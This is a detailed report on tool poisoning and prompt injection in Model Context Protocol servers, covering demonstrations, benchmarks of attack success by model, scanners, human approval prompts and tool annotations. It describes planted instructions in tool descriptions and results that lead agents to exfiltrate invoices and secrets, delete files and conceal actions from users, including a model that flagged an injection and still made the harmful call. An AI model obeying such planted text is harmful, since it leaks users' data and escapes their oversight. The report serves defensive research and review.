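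Two days later, Invariant Labs added an experiment without a malicious server, in which it sent the user a WhatsApp message containing planted instructions. These reached the model when the agent listed the chats. This is indirect prompt injection, the broader kind of attack that MCPSEC looks for. The attack needed some adaptation and obtained only the user's contacts. Invariant Labs suggested that models may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions.

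Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (April 23, 2025) described another demonstration, in which the planted instruction took effect only when the user typed a common phrase that the attacker had chosen. The model then forwarded the conversation up to that point. A reviewer's test run would miss the attack unless it included that phrase.

These demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible. Invariant Labs didn't report how often its attempts failed, so readers can't estimate the success rate from its results.

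### 2026: a disclosed weakness and a reported attack pattern

Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* describes a weakness in Context7, a popular server that supplies coding assistants with software documentation. Anyone who registered a software library with Context7 could add rules for AI assistants, which the server passed on unfiltered. In a test by the security company Noma Labs, planted rules led an assistant to send out files containing secrets and then delete local files. Noma Labs disclosed the flaw on February 18, 2026, and Upstash, the company behind Context7, released a fix on February 23. There is no evidence that anyone exploited it.

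The planted text arrived in the tool's results, so this wasn't tool poisoning in the strict sense, and a review of Context7's tool definitions wouldn't have found it.

On June 30, Microsoft (2026) described an attack on a finance team's agent. The agent answers questions about invoices and uses an outside company's server to check bank details. The team's service owner approved the server without a separate security review. A developer then adds instructions, disguised as formatting guidance, to the server's tool description, while the tool's name and the summary that users see stay the same. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent collects the last 30 unpaid invoices and sends a summary of them to the outside server. The analyst gets a plausible answer and sees nothing unusual.

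Every step is within the agent's permissions, so the default settings may not produce an alert. Microsoft therefore advises companies to review changes to tool descriptions as strictly as changes to a system prompt.

The status of this case is less clear than the others. Microsoft says the techniques appeared in 2026 against "a growing range of enterprise agents", which would make them real attacks. But it names no victim, gives no count, and presents the invoice story as a pattern rather than one incident. Microsoft also recommends its own security products at each step in the post.

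### Few confirmed incidents

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public account of a named organization losing data because of instructions planted in a tool description. Some victims may not have noticed the loss or may have kept quiet about it. Most of the evidence about the danger so far comes from experiments.

For *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 servers from six public catalogues. They searched the tool descriptions in four of them for phrases and labels typical of planted instructions, and found 18 suspicious servers. Most were demonstrations, including one built to teach people about vulnerabilities. Five had apparently honest descriptions that directed the model to call another tool. The search could detect only the listed phrases and labels, so it may have missed poisoned servers.

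Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports more worrying results from OX Security, which analyzed 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. Prompt injection or tool poisoning appeared in 22% of the MCP servers that the company flagged. This figure doesn't show how common poisoning is among all servers, or whether anyone lost data. OX Security also found that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed, so there was no clean version to compare them with.

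### Two benchmarks of older models

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large test of tool poisoning. The researchers used 353 tools from 45 real servers to produce 1,348 test cases, each pairing an ordinary user request with a poisoned tool. Language models drafted the cases, and people checked them. The tested model received the poisoned definition along with the server's legitimate tools. An attack counted as successful if the model tried to carry out the harmful action with one of the legitimate tools. The researchers recorded the calls models proposed, so the results measure compliance and not actual damage.

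The 20 agents tested came from 16 models, because four sizes of Qwen3 each ran with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. The attacks had an average success rate of 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, against OpenAI's o1-mini.

Shadowing worked best when it only altered a call the user wanted anyway, for instance by changing an email's recipient. These attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time on average, compared with 26.7% for shadowing that required an unrelated call. A user who checks only the tool's name before approving a call would miss these alterations.

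Models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. When an attack failed, the model usually did what the user had asked without commenting on the planted text. In 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues count these calls as failed attacks because they are less stealthy, but a user is unlikely to consider them safe.

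They also conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The evidence for this is mixed. Turning on reasoning more than doubled the attack success rate for every size of Qwen3, including a rise from 14.0% to 41.8% for the 8B version. But the 14B version was less vulnerable than the 8B one, and attacks succeeded far less often against Claude 3.7 Sonnet (34.3%) than against the small model Phi-4 (70.2%).

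*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 10 models with 2,000 attacks of 12 types. It ran real tools and checked the results, for example whether a file had changed. Instructions planted in the tool description succeeded 20.21% of the time. The average success rate across all attacks was 40.35%, but that includes many attacks that don't rely on the description, such as false error messages in a tool's results.

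The table compares that test with MCPTox for some of the models. A dash means that the benchmark didn't include the model.

| Model | Released | MCPTox | MCP Security Bench, planted description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 2024 | 72.8% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 70.9% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 61.8% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 59.7% | 52.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 34.3% | – |
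| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 24.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 14.1% | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | – | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | – | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | – | 18.4% |

GPT-4o mini looks very vulnerable in MCPTox and nearly immune in MCP Security Bench. The wording of the planted text probably explains much of the gap. MCP Security Bench added a command to the description, while MCPTox wrote each instruction to fit the server's tools and the user's likely requests. When Wang and colleagues put commands from an older benchmark into descriptions, Qwen3-8B followed them at most 0.1% of the time. A success rate therefore applies only to the model and attacks tested, and it shouldn't be used as a general safety score.

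The benchmark also bears on Invariant Labs' suggestion that models trust tool descriptions more than tool results. Zhang and colleagues tested instructions planted in tool results and disguised as the user's. GPT-5 followed these in 0.3% of cases, against 48.9% for instructions planted in descriptions. GPT-4o mini did the reverse, following 91.8% of those in results and 2.6% of those in descriptions. A model that resists one kind of planted instruction may therefore not resist the other. Perhaps OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to distrust tool results but not tool descriptions.

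### Results for 2026 models

Shaikh and Montaruli tested newer models in July 2026 and published the results in November. They combined 18 models with 45 attack scenarios and 12 setups. Eleven setups were frameworks, which are software kits for building agents, and the other called OpenAI's interface directly. In each run, the agent had access to a legitimate server, a malicious server and a folder containing a planted secret. A separate web server stood in for the attacker's and recorded any request it received.

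Attacks succeeded in 2,113 (22.9%) of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict. The rate was 27.2% for the 26 scenarios that put the instructions in the tool description rather than elsewhere, such as in tool results.

"Success" covers outcomes of different severity. The stand-in server received a request in 742 runs, and in 255 of those, or 2.8% of all runs, the request contained the secret. That percentage understates the risk of a leak, because in another 1,067 runs the agent called a dummy tool on the malicious server. The tool didn't forward anything, but a real attacker would have kept whatever the call contained. But in 290 of the successes, the agent only read the secret file and didn't send it anywhere.

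The differences between models were large.

| Model | Released | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2026 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2024 | 21.6% |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 24.3% |
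| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 2025 | 29.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2025 | 34.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 2025 | 38.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2025 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | 44.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 2024 | 49.7% |

In these results, more capable models were not consistently easier to attack. Anthropic's three 2026 models were far more resistant than its 2025 models, but Mistral Large 3 was about twice as vulnerable as Mistral Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is how much each company invests in training its models to resist such attacks.

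Refusals have also become more common, at least in some models. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of its 530 runs and cited the poisoned description as the reason. But in 4 of Claude Sonnet 5's 10 failures, the model identified the planted text as a prompt injection and still made the harmful call. A host that relies on the model's warnings would have to stop the call itself.

A model can also have a low attack success rate for reasons other than resistance to attacks. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 70.9% in MCPTox but 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's study, although the two may have tested different versions of the model. MCPTox counted tool calls that the model proposed, while Shaikh and Montaruli required the agent to carry them out. They also didn't measure how often each model completed ordinary tasks, so R1 may have avoided some attacks only because it was bad at using tools.

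Even an average of 1.5% isn't negligible. When the researchers repeated the whole experiment, 93.5% of combinations gave the same verdict, so a low average probably means that only a few scenarios work on that model, but work fairly consistently. An attacker needs only one of them. The scenarios also came from published techniques, which newer models may have seen in training, and nobody adapted them to individual models.

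#### Little protection from the frameworks

None of the frameworks checked tool descriptions for planted instructions. Nine of the twelve setups had overall attack success rates between 23% and 26%. Two frameworks had lower rates by accident. Pydantic AI (16.6%) rejects duplicate tool names, which blocked 14 scenarios, and AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed. Attacks succeeded most often against smolagents (34.4%), which presents tools to the model as program code.

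Shaikh and Montaruli reported five problems to four organizations, which rejected all five reports as outside their responsibility. The maintainers of MCP's software kit pointed to the host's review of tool calls. LangChain replied that its library should pass on server information exactly as it receives it. Microsoft and deepset, the company behind Haystack, said their software treats connected servers as trusted, though deepset agreed to explain this better in its documentation.

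These replies are partly reasonable. A library that silently deleted suspicious sentences would also damage honest descriptions, and anyone who installs a local server is already trusting its code. But a company that connects an outside server can't assume some other layer has screened the tool definitions, so it has to screen them itself.

### Screening a definition by hand

The reviewer needs the complete tool list as the server returns it, including the parameter descriptions. A short script can fetch it without involving an agent. Giving the list to an agent with access to files or email would expose that agent to any planted text.

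Four questions cover the documented cases, but honest text can resemble a planted instruction. *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (2026), from the small company Workloft, gives real examples of such text, including a tool's request that the model treat its input as data and never as instructions. The table includes that example and some invented ones.

| Question | Suspicious | Probably honest |
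|---|---|---|
| Does any sentence direct the model about something other than this tool? | A calculator with rules for sending email | A tool that asks the model to treat its input as data |
| Does it name other tools? | A trivia tool that changes how another supplier's tool works | A file tool that recommends a better one on the same server |
| Does it ask for data that the job doesn't need? | A calculator that collects private keys | A bug reporter that asks for the software version |
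| Does it ask for silence toward the user? | A tool that asks the model to hide where a message is going | A tool that asks the model not to repeat a password in its reply |

The clearest warning sign is an instruction not to tell the user about an action. Honest suppliers sometimes want the model to leave out a password or a technical identifier, but they have little reason to hide an action. Reviewers should reject a tool if its description includes an instruction not to mention reading a file or changing a recipient.

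For the question about data, the reviewer can ask what the tool would do without each parameter. The model is unlikely to do this. In MCP Security Bench, tools with an unnecessary parameter, such as the name of the language model, received the information in 76.5% of cases, and GPT-5 supplied it in 98.75%. A model's name is hardly sensitive, but an unnecessary parameter called `context` or `notes` could collect much more.

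Mentions of other tools are the hardest to judge. Li and Gao found an email tool whose description includes an instruction to call `mark_email_as_handled` afterward, which removes the message from the inbox. The supplier probably meant this as a convenience. It helps to check who owns the other tool, because a supplier has good reason to explain how its own tools work together but not to set rules for another supplier's tools. The reviewer can also ask the supplier to replace the command with a statement of fact, such as "Emails stay in the inbox until `mark_email_as_handled` removes them." The model still has the information about how the tools fit together, and the user can decide whether to remove the message.

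The reviewer should repeat this check looking at all the connected servers together, because a sentence about "the email tool" may be harmless if the server has its own email tool, but may be shadowing if the only email tool belongs to another server.

### What scanners catch

Invariant Labs released a scanner for planted instructions on April 11, 2025, ten days after it first demonstrated the attack (*Introducing MCP-Scan*, 2025). The simplest scanners search tool descriptions for fixed patterns, such as a command followed by the name of a tool or a web address.

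Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner of this kind and tested it on their 45 scenarios and on 125 honest descriptions from ten public servers.

| Check | Scenarios caught, of 45 | Honest descriptions flagged, of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction patterns | 20 | 6 |
| Encoded text | 0 | 1 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 | 3 |
| Any of the three | 20 | 9 |

The scanner missed more than half of the scenarios. Some of these had instructions outside the description, in places it didn't scan, and others used forms its patterns didn't cover. The length check caught nothing the instruction check had missed, and it penalizes suppliers who write full descriptions.

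Six of the nine false alarms came from legitimate references to another tool on the same server. Those references help the model choose the right tool, so suppliers shouldn't remove them just to avoid these alarms. A reviewer can usually clear such an alarm in a few seconds by checking that both tools belong to the same supplier.

An alarm's usefulness depends on how rare poisoning is. Suppose a company scans 1,000 tools, one of which is poisoned. At the rates in the table, the scanner would flag about 72 unpoisoned tools and have a 44% chance of flagging the poisoned one. Nearly every alarm would be false, and the reviewer would learn little from a clean result. The scanner is still useful for deciding which definitions to read first.

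Workloft reports much better results for its own scanner, which caught all 20 poisoned samples and flagged none of 42 real tools. But the company planted the samples itself, and 42 tools are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent. Workloft acknowledges that some planted instructions would get past its checks.

A language model can judge what a sentence asks for, which a fixed pattern can't, so it should be better at separating honest guidance from planted instructions. There is less evidence on how well this works in practice. Zhang and colleagues tested MCIP, a small model trained to detect risky tool interactions. Across all 12 types of attack, it reduced the average success rate from 40.35% to 28.69%, but the share of user tasks that agents completed also fell, from 56.50% to 48.91%. To weigh the two effects, the researchers multiply the share of tasks completed by the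 share of attacks that failed:

```
NRP = PUA × (1 − ASR)
```

NRP stands for net resilient performance, PUA for performance under attack and ASR for attack success rate. GPT-5's NRP fell from 53.0% to 46.7% with the defense, because the defense blocked few additional attacks but many legitimate tasks. The average NRP over all ten models rose by only 1.2 points.

MCIP monitors an agent's interactions as they happen, so a false alarm can interrupt the user's work. A false alarm from a model that screens definitions before approval would only take up some of a reviewer's time. The screening model should have no tools, since it also reads the planted text and might follow it. It should also quote the sentence that raised the alarm, so the reviewer can check that sentence against the four questions.

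## What a human reviewer sees, approves and can miss

Someone who has the full text of a tool definition can screen it by hand in a few minutes. But most people who approve tools see only what the host displays, and that differs between installing a server, accepting its tools, confirming a call and reading the log afterwards.

### Installing a server

When someone installs a local server from a link, Visual Studio Code shows the command it is about to run, according to a July 2025 post on the blog den.dev. This is useful because a local server can run any code on the user's machine. But the command usually contains little more than a package name, which doesn't show what the package does.

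Microsoft's *Add and manage MCP servers in VS Code* says that VS Code also asks whether the user trusts a server when the server first starts or its configuration changes. The dialog links to the configuration, but it doesn't appear if the user starts the server directly from the configuration file. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* explains that servers that come with a project can also start without a separate prompt once the user trusts the project. Someone who trusts a colleague's project when opening it may therefore start a tool server without noticing. Mistral AI's coding agent Vibe lists the configuration files it finds in a folder before the user trusts the folder, but doesn't analyze them.

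Claude users can install a server, which Anthropic calls a connector, from a directory. Each connector's page describes its uses and whether it can read or write. Users then sign in to the service, and Anthropic's connector guide advises them to review the access requested at this step. The guide also warns that custom connectors, which users add by web address, may connect to services Anthropic hasn't verified.

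At this point, a person needs to know who publishes the server, which version will run, and which files or accounts it can reach. The command and the sign-in page show some of this, but neither would show that `sync_notes` deletes files.

### Accepting its tools

VS Code can list a server's tools and lets the user switch each one on or off. Its approval manager groups tools by server, and the user can trust all of a server's tools with a single checkbox, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. One click can approve a tool that deletes data along with twenty that read it.

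On Claude's business plans, an owner can set each tool, or a whole category such as "write/delete", to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and individual users can't override the choice. In Claude Science, another Anthropic product, every tool from a custom connector starts at "Ask each time", according to Anthropic's *Custom connectors*.

A "write/delete" label would alert an administrator to `sync_notes`. But the same label covers saving a new note and deleting an old one, and it leaves out the upload. To choose a setting, the administrator needs to know the worst thing the tool can do in normal use.

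### Confirming a single call

A VS Code approval prompt includes the tool's name and inputs, but the user may have to expand the details to see the inputs, according to Microsoft's *Use tools with agents*. In sessions with Copilot, Microsoft's coding agent, the user can allow or skip the call but can't edit its inputs.

Microsoft's security guide advises users to check the inputs as well as the agent's explanation, and to check the destination and effect of an external action. For `sync_notes`, even a user who follows this advice carefully can't find the destination in the prompt.

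Many calls run without an approval prompt. Saved approvals let later calls through, and VS Code automatically approves calls from a local server that runs in its sandbox, according to Microsoft's *MCP configuration reference*. Suppose an administrator puts `sync_notes` in the sandbox, with permission to write to the notes folder and reach the supplier's cloud. The tool could then upload and delete notes every day without a prompt.

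Administrators should also test any setting that is supposed to force an approval prompt. Microsoft's approvals guide describes a setting that makes a tool always require manual approval, but its security guide warns that such a policy doesn't necessarily make a person confirm each call in a Copilot session.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a model now makes most of these decisions. Since August 14, 2026, "auto mode" has been the default for most subscribers. In this mode, a classifier checks each call for irreversible, destructive or out-of-bounds actions. If the classifier repeatedly blocks calls, the session returns to manual approval, according to 9to5Mac's *PSA*.

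### Reading the log afterwards

The Model Context Protocol's November 2025 specification advises hosts to log tool use for audits. VS Code keeps each call and its output in the conversation but collapses the details by default. Expanding a `sync_notes` call would show the folder path and the result "Notes synced." That confirms the call happened but doesn't show which notes the tool uploaded or deleted.

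According to Microsoft's security guide, VS Code's list of changed files doesn't include every change made by external tools, and stopping an agent doesn't undo completed actions. Microsoft recommends checking the affected service directly. A reviewer would have to compare the notes folder with an earlier copy, which is possible only if somebody made one.

### Who asks before a destructive call?

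Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, measured how often the host or the server requests a person's confirmation before a tool deletes data, sends a message, moves money or runs arbitrary commands. The host can show a prompt before forwarding the call. The server can use elicitation, a protocol feature for sending the host a question to show the user.

#### The servers

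The researchers sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official registry, taking the 200 with the most GitHub stars and 800 at random. A program flagged tools that might be destructive. Two AI models then classified 366 of them from the code, and a third model settled disagreements. The models judged 269 to be destructive. Human reviewers checked 60 of the classified tools and agreed with the models on the type of confirmation for 58.

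| What the server does before a destructive action | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Marks the tool as destructive, but doesn't ask | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| Asks the user, but goes ahead if the host can't show the question | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

The combined share for the first two rows, about 90% (95% interval 82% to 95%), is more certain than the share for either row alone. Even among the 168 tools that use elicitation by default, 130 can still run if the host can't show the question.

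#### The hosts

Yao and colleagues also traced the default path of a tool call through the code of 41 popular open-source hosts. Sixteen were software kits for building agents, and 25 were finished applications.

| Default before an ordinary tool call | Applications | Software kits |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts the user | 7 | 0 |
| Decides from the tool's annotations | 1 | 0 |
| A classifier decides | 1 | 0 |
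| No approval step | 16 | 16 |

Some applications, including VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed, ask the user for approval, while others, including Cline, Goose, LibreChat and n8n, don't. Most of the software kits let developers add an approval step, but none enables one by default.

The researchers then paired every destructive tool in the sample with every host. Under default settings, 60.7% of the pairs with applications had no enforced approval, compared with 74.9% of the pairs across all 41 hosts. In another 3.9% of the pairs with applications, a classifier made the decision.

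These are shares of possible combinations, not of real calls, and every host counts equally regardless of how many people use it. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, lowered the applications figure to 47.5%, though the researchers relied on documentation for these seven. The flagging program had also missed most destructive tools, and including an estimate for the missed tools raised the figure for all 41 hosts to 77.3%. Because the percentages depend heavily on which hosts are included, an administrator learns more by checking the default setting of the host their company uses.

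#### Tests with a note-deleting tool

The researchers checked their reading of the code by building a test server with a tool called `delete_note` and asking agents to delete one note. The coding agent opencode and four software kits deleted it without asking for approval. Crush and Codex CLI asked first, and canceling the dialog stopped the call.

In a second test, the list of notes contained a planted instruction to also delete another note, "tax records 2025". Four inexpensive models running on the four software kits deleted that note in 479 of 960 runs. A fifth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never did. The other four models ranged from 10 to 215 deletions in 240 runs each, so the average of about half is not a reliable estimate for any particular model.

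One version of the tool required the parameter `confirm=true`. When the planted text didn't mention this parameter, models that attempted the deletion still supplied it and succeeded in 127 of 169 runs. A supplier who adds such a parameter as a safeguard therefore doesn't put a person in control.

#### Why each side leaves it to the other

The specification says that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny tool calls, but it doesn't enforce this or say what a server should do when it can't reach the user. A server's developer can reasonably expect the host to ask the user for confirmation, and the developer of a software kit can just as reasonably leave that prompt to whoever builds the application. Yao and colleagues report that the developers of one mapping server skip their own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

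The server also can't detect whether the host has already requested the user's approval. Some users will get two prompts for the same deletion if the server prompts them too, and others will get none if it doesn't. Yao and colleagues suggest letting hosts declare that they obtain human approval, so that a server can refuse only when no approval has been requested.

They estimated what other defaults would change for the 25 applications:

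| Default | Destructive calls with no approval | Destructive calls refused | Prompts for flagged but harmless tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host shows servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless a tool is marked read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a human answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

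Hosts could therefore close most of the gap by themselves, but users would get many more prompts for harmless calls. The result in the third row also depends on suppliers marking their tools honestly. The study measures only whether a person has to decide, not whether they understand the question.

### When the definition changes after approval

A server can change a tool's definition after somebody has approved it, as in the WhatsApp demonstration. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists this "rug pull" among 38 threats to the protocol. Honest suppliers also change definitions when they add a feature or correct a mistake, which the protocol allows. Microsoft's Visual Studio, a separate program from VS Code, can update tool descriptions while it is running.

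An old approval may carry over when a tool's description changes. In Zed, a code editor, a permission rule identifies a tool by its server and name, as in `mcp:github:create_issue`. The rule doesn't include the description, so it still matches after the description changes. VS Code's trust dialog reappears when the server's configuration changes, but the configuration contains only a command or web address and its settings. In one of Microsoft's sample configurations, the command specifies the "latest" version of a package, so a new release could bring new code and new descriptions while the configuration stays the same.

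A host, or a gateway between a company's hosts and its servers, can catch changed definitions as follows:

1. When somebody approves a tool, save its complete definition, including the parameter descriptions and annotations.
2. Compute a hash of the definition. A hash is a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint: changing even one letter of the text produces a different hash. Sort the fields first, so that a different order alone doesn't count as a change.
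3. Each time the server sends its tool list, compute the hashes again and compare them with the saved ones. Do this before the model receives the list, which may contain planted text.
4. If a hash has changed or a tool is new, withhold that tool. Show the reviewer the old and new text with the differences marked.
5. Ask for approval again, and cancel any saved "always allow" for the old version.

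In Python, the second step takes a few lines:

```python
import hashlib, json

def fingerprint(tool):
    text = json.dumps(tool, sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()
```

If the supplier changes "Sync notes" to "Sync notes, including attachments," the hash shows only that the description changed. With the saved text, the reviewer can see that photos and PDFs may now leave the computer too.

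Since July 2026, the specification has required that a server's tool list not vary between connections. An administrator's saved hash of the list should therefore match the list every employee's host receives. A malicious server may ignore this rule, so the comparison should use the list each host actually receives.

Shen and colleagues recommend signed definitions, among other measures, against this kind of threat. A signature can show that the text comes from the supplier but not that anyone has approved the latest version, so it complements the comparison.

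Neither measure detects a change to a tool's code when its definition stays the same, which is what happened with `postmark-mcp`. Pinning the approved version of a local server prevents most such changes. The supplier of a remote server can replace the code at any time without changing the hash.

### How well people judge these requests

There is little research on how people approve agents' actions. The three 2026 studies below tested approval prompts and permission rules, but none compared different tool descriptions.

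In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each used one of four types of prompt to judge 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user has said that an auditor may receive only summary totals, but the agent asks to send the auditor `report.csv`, which contains the individual invoices.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
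|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in the prompt | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information seems to have helped reviewers, although they took longer and rejected slightly more safe requests. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The prompt for `sync_notes` gives at most about as much information as the prompt in the second row, and reviewers who saw that much still approved more than two in five unsafe requests. Real users might do worse, since they rarely expect half of all requests to be unsafe.

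Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of those overreaching actions. About a third of them let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet, and about a third let it read recent bank transactions.

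Not all of these approvals were mistakes. For example, most people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which the user might well appreciate. But the prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. A reviewer who sees `sync_notes` and a folder path has much less information.

Hossain and colleagues cite a 2012 study that found a similar problem with phone apps. Few people noticed or understood the permissions an app requested at installation. The comparison with agents is imperfect because phones enforce the permissions they list and describe them in standard terms. Phone users also saw the request once per app, while an agent may ask for approval dozens of times a day.

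### Won't more prompts lead to habitual clicking?

Reviewers will probably approve prompts without reading them if most are for harmless calls. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. Most of the requests are probably safe, so a careful user would approve most of them too. But *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) reports that only three of the 16 AI agent users it surveyed said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

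Reducing the number of prompts doesn't necessarily make people more careful with the rest. Some of Yan's participants set standing rules for four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% for people who had to decide on every action. The groups didn't see exactly the same prompts, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

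Limiting what each approval covers is a more promising approach. Li, Khabra and colleagues built a program called ConLeash that offers choices such as allowing a search only within the current folder, then asks again when a call goes outside that limit. They replayed 50 real work sessions containing 291 calls that exceeded what the user had approved. ConLeash caught 278 of them, Claude Code's auto mode caught 6, and a saved "Always Allow" caught none. The comparison favors ConLeash because the researchers labeled the calls using its own definition of a limit, while auto mode is meant to catch actions that are dangerous in themselves.

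Limiting approval to one folder would keep `sync_notes` out of other folders, but it wouldn't control the deletions, because the input is the same whether the tool is about to delete forty notes or none. The supplier could fix this by having the first call only list the notes it would delete, and by blocking deletion until a person approves the list. The user could then check which notes would be deleted, and the host wouldn't need to interrupt when the list was empty.

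### Approving `sync_notes`

An administrator who has received a request to install `sync_notes` could proceed as follows:

1. Record the publisher and the exact package version, or the web address if the server is remote.
2. Fetch the complete definition and screen it for planted instructions.
3. Write down what the description leaves unanswered. Look for the answers in the code, ask the supplier about the rest, and try the tool on copies of some notes, including one already deleted from the cloud.
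4. Decide which folders the tool may use and whether each call needs approval. Then check that the host really does ask, using a harmless test tool like the one Yao and colleagues built.
5. Save the definition, its hash and the answers. Repeat the review when the definition or the version changes.

For the third step, "Sync notes." leaves at least these questions open:

| Question | What the administrator finds | What to do |
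|---|---|---|
| What leaves the computer? | The full text of every note in the folder | Keep confidential notes in a different folder |
| Who receives it? | The supplier's cloud, while an analytics service gets a usage count | Check that company rules allow both |
| How long does the supplier keep the notes, and who can read them? | The code doesn't show this | Get a written answer from the supplier |
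| Does the tool change local files? | It deletes notes that are no longer in the cloud | Require approval for every call |
| Can the user recover a deleted note? | Unclear from the code | Test it, and keep a separate backup |
| Do notes written on a phone arrive on this computer? | No, the tool only uploads | Tell the users |
| Does a call cost money? | The code shows no charge | Check the supplier's price list |

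If the supplier doesn't answer the third question, the administrator might still approve the tool for a folder of meeting agendas, but not for client notes. Users won't learn about the upload or the deletions from the host's prompt, so the administrator should tell them: "This tool uploads your notes and can delete them from this computer. Make a copy first."

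## Declaring a tool's effects in a standard form

The administrator who approved `sync_notes` had to read the code and write the warning about uploads and deletions by hand. If suppliers declared such effects in standard fields, a host could show the warning or apply a company's rules automatically. The Model Context Protocol has had four true-or-false fields for this since March 2025, and they make up most of a tool's annotations.

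### The four annotations

The meanings and defaults below come from the Model Context Protocol's schema reference. The last column comes from the March 2026 post by the protocol's maintainers.

| Annotation | Meaning of "true" | If the supplier leaves it out | What a host might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | Assume false | Skip the confirmation if true |
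| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not just add them | Assume true | Show a warning if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | Assume false | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open-ended set of outside parties | Assume true | Treat the results as untrusted if true |

`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` matter only if the tool isn't read-only. The reference explains `openWorldHint` by contrasting a web search tool (open) with a memory tool (closed).

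All four annotations are hints, and the protocol does not ensure that they are accurate. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. According to the schema reference, clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server. Each host decides which servers it trusts.

The July 2026 revision of the specification did not change the four fields. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists dozens of differences from the November 2025 version, and none of them concern tool annotations.

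Suppliers can still honestly disagree about how to apply the definitions. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the reference for the official C# software kit, says that read-only tools don't create, update or delete data "in any system". By that standard, a search tool isn't read-only if its supplier saves every query. But a supplier who takes "its environment" to mean the user's files and accounts would mark the same tool read-only.

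### What suppliers filled in for 98,291 tools

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) surveys how suppliers use these fields. A snapshot of the official registry from July 27, 2026 listed 18,688 different servers, of which 9,234 had a remote address. Trofimov and Novikov requested the tool list from each of these, and 4,838 returned at least one tool.

One publisher, registered as `io.github.pipeworx-io`, supplied 44,227 of the 98,291 tools (45.0%) and set all four fields on every one. Excluding this publisher changes the results greatly.

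| | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one field set | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four fields set | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No annotation | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| `destructiveHint` set, but on a read-only tool, where it has no meaning | 52.8% | 26.0% |
| `destructiveHint` set where it applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

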